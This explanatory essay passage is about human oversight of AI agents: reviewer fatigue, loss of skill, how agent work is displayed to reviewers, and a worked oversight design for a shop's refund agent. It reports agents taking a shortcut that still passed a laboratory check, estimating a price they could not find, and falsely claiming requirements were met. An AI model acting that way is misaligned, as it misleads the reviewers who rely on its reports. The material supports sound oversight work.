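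Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that training could make the problem worse, because a tired reviewer approves whatever is easy to skim. If a developer treats those approvals as evidence of good work, training will reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely.

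Their evidence for the loss of skill is mostly indirect. They cite research on reduced vigilance and critical thinking among users of automated systems, and a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. These findings make the argument plausible, but to confirm it, researchers would have to spend months following people who oversee agents and testing whether they get worse at catching mistakes.

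Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, so its user has to keep track of a plan as the agent carries it out. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out.

Passi and Singh show why the skill matters. They observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The laboratory's researchers found the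 shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, and they recognized it because they knew how their laboratory does such analyses.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The laboratory uses one programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. An agent that overlooks this difference shifts every label by one video frame, but the code still runs and the graph still looks right.

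These cases come from one laboratory, so they can't show how common such errors are or whether anyone's skills are declining. The critics' evidence is also less independent than it looks, because Samir Passi is an author of both papers and of the interview study.

Developers of approval gates argue that people will pay more attention if they get fewer questions and the remaining ones matter. Their best evidence is that testers in Anthropic's planted-command study caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But testers also missed most of the dangerous commands early on, and no one in the study saw only a few selected prompts.

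Yan's simulated day comes closer to such a test. Participants who saw only the 10 actions a model had escalated caught no more of the overreach than those who decided on all 18, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

Removing routine prompts may reduce fatigue now but also take away practice that people will need later. To save attention, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. They also recommend that staff preserve their skills by regularly doing the underlying task without AI and by recording their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. They concede that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that companies could misuse records of each reviewer's performance.

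### A clearer display can make people overconfident

Asking people better questions might help even if asking fewer doesn't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, to test how best to present an agent's work. They used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for an agent that works in a web browser.

In the first study, participants saw the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. They found the record long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

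The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart made that process most prominent.

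For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Every participant judged four answers with this new display and four with the standard record. Half of the answers were wrong. (The counts in the table follow from the published averages.)

| | Standard record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
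| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants no longer rejected two right answers. They detected the same number of wrong answers as before and were about 40 seconds faster, although with so few people the time saving could be due to chance.

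The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard record, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer, so a company could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, they were about equally confident whether the answer was right or wrong. The evidence is also thin, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect on missed errors only just excludes zero.

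The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the list by hand but based it on the agent's account, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A company that builds such a checklist should fill it in from evidence the agent didn't write, such as a payment record, and leave an item open when there is no such evidence.

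### Dividing up the work of a refund agent

Suppose the online shop, which sells in the EU, introduces an agent that answers customers and handles refunds and account changes. The limits and volumes below are invented, and another shop would set its own limits.

| Decision | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to €50 to the original card, after the warehouse has scanned the return | A fixed rule approves it | Every condition is a field in the shop's database |
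| Refund to a different card, or above the price paid | A fixed rule blocks it | The agent never needs to do this; staff can make rare exceptions themselves |
| Other refunds of up to €200, such as for damaged goods | A reviewer model approves it or passes it to a person | Someone has to read the message and look at the photos, but the possible loss is small |
| New delivery address before dispatch, from a logged-in customer | A reviewer model approves it or passes it to a person | Usually harmless, but the order history may suggest fraud |
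| Refund above €200, or any exception to the refund policy | A person in customer service | The shop hasn't written down what it wants in such cases |
| New email address for a customer who can't log in | A person in customer service | The request may come from a thief, and a mistake gives away the account |
| Closing an account for suspected fraud | A senior member of staff | The effect on the customer may be serious, and she must be able to contest it |

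The model can approve a refund request but can't refuse one. Any request it doesn't approve goes to a person, so no customer is denied a refund because of a model error that nobody reviewed. The model should check what the customer writes against the shop's records, because a dishonest customer can claim that a manager has already agreed to the refund.

One more rule covers steps that look acceptable separately but cause harm together. A thief could change the email address on an account and then redirect an expensive parcel. The shop therefore blocks new delivery addresses for three days after any change to the login details, unless a person has spoken to the customer.

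Suppose 10,000 requests arrive in a month. Fixed rules settle 7,000, and 400 go straight to staff. The model receives the other 2,600, approves 2,400 and sends 200 to staff. Staff then have 600 decisions to make, which take 40 hours at four minutes each.

The shop also mixes 300 of the model's 2,400 approvals, chosen at random and unmarked, into the staff's queue, and staff decide them without seeing the model's verdict. This takes another 20 hours, but it tests the model and keeps the staff in practice with ordinary cases. An employee in finance, who has no targets for fast replies, investigates every disagreement using payment and warehouse records. She also checks a sample of the refunds that the fixed rules approved and some cases on which staff and the model agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. The shop plants a few fraudulent requests to test how well the staff are doing.

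The head of customer service is accountable for the whole arrangement. She can stop the agent and revoke its access at any time. To restart it after an incident, she needs the finance employee's agreement and must record her reasons.

Before launch, the shop also decides which findings would return the model's decisions to people:

- **Too many wrong approvals.** The shop accepts a rate of 1%, or about three in the 300 audited cases. If the audit finds seven or more, people take over. At a true rate of 1%, this would happen by chance in about 3% of months. At a true rate of 3%, the audit would trigger it in about four months out of five.
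- **A single serious case.** If the model lets a thief redirect a parcel, people decide all address changes until the shop knows why.
- **A new model.** When the agent's or the reviewer's model changes, people decide these cases until the new combination has passed the shop's test cases.
- **A new purpose.** If the shop wants the agent to decide who may pay in instalments, it is moving into credit assessment, which the AI Act may treat as high-risk. People make those decisions until the shop has checked its legal duties.

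Taking back all 2,400 approvals would add 160 hours of work a month, roughly one full-time job. The shop needs to know in advance who would do it, or tell customers that refunds will take longer. If the planted requests show that staff approve nearly everything, handing them the decisions won't make refunds safer, so the shop should hold the payments until experienced staff can check them.
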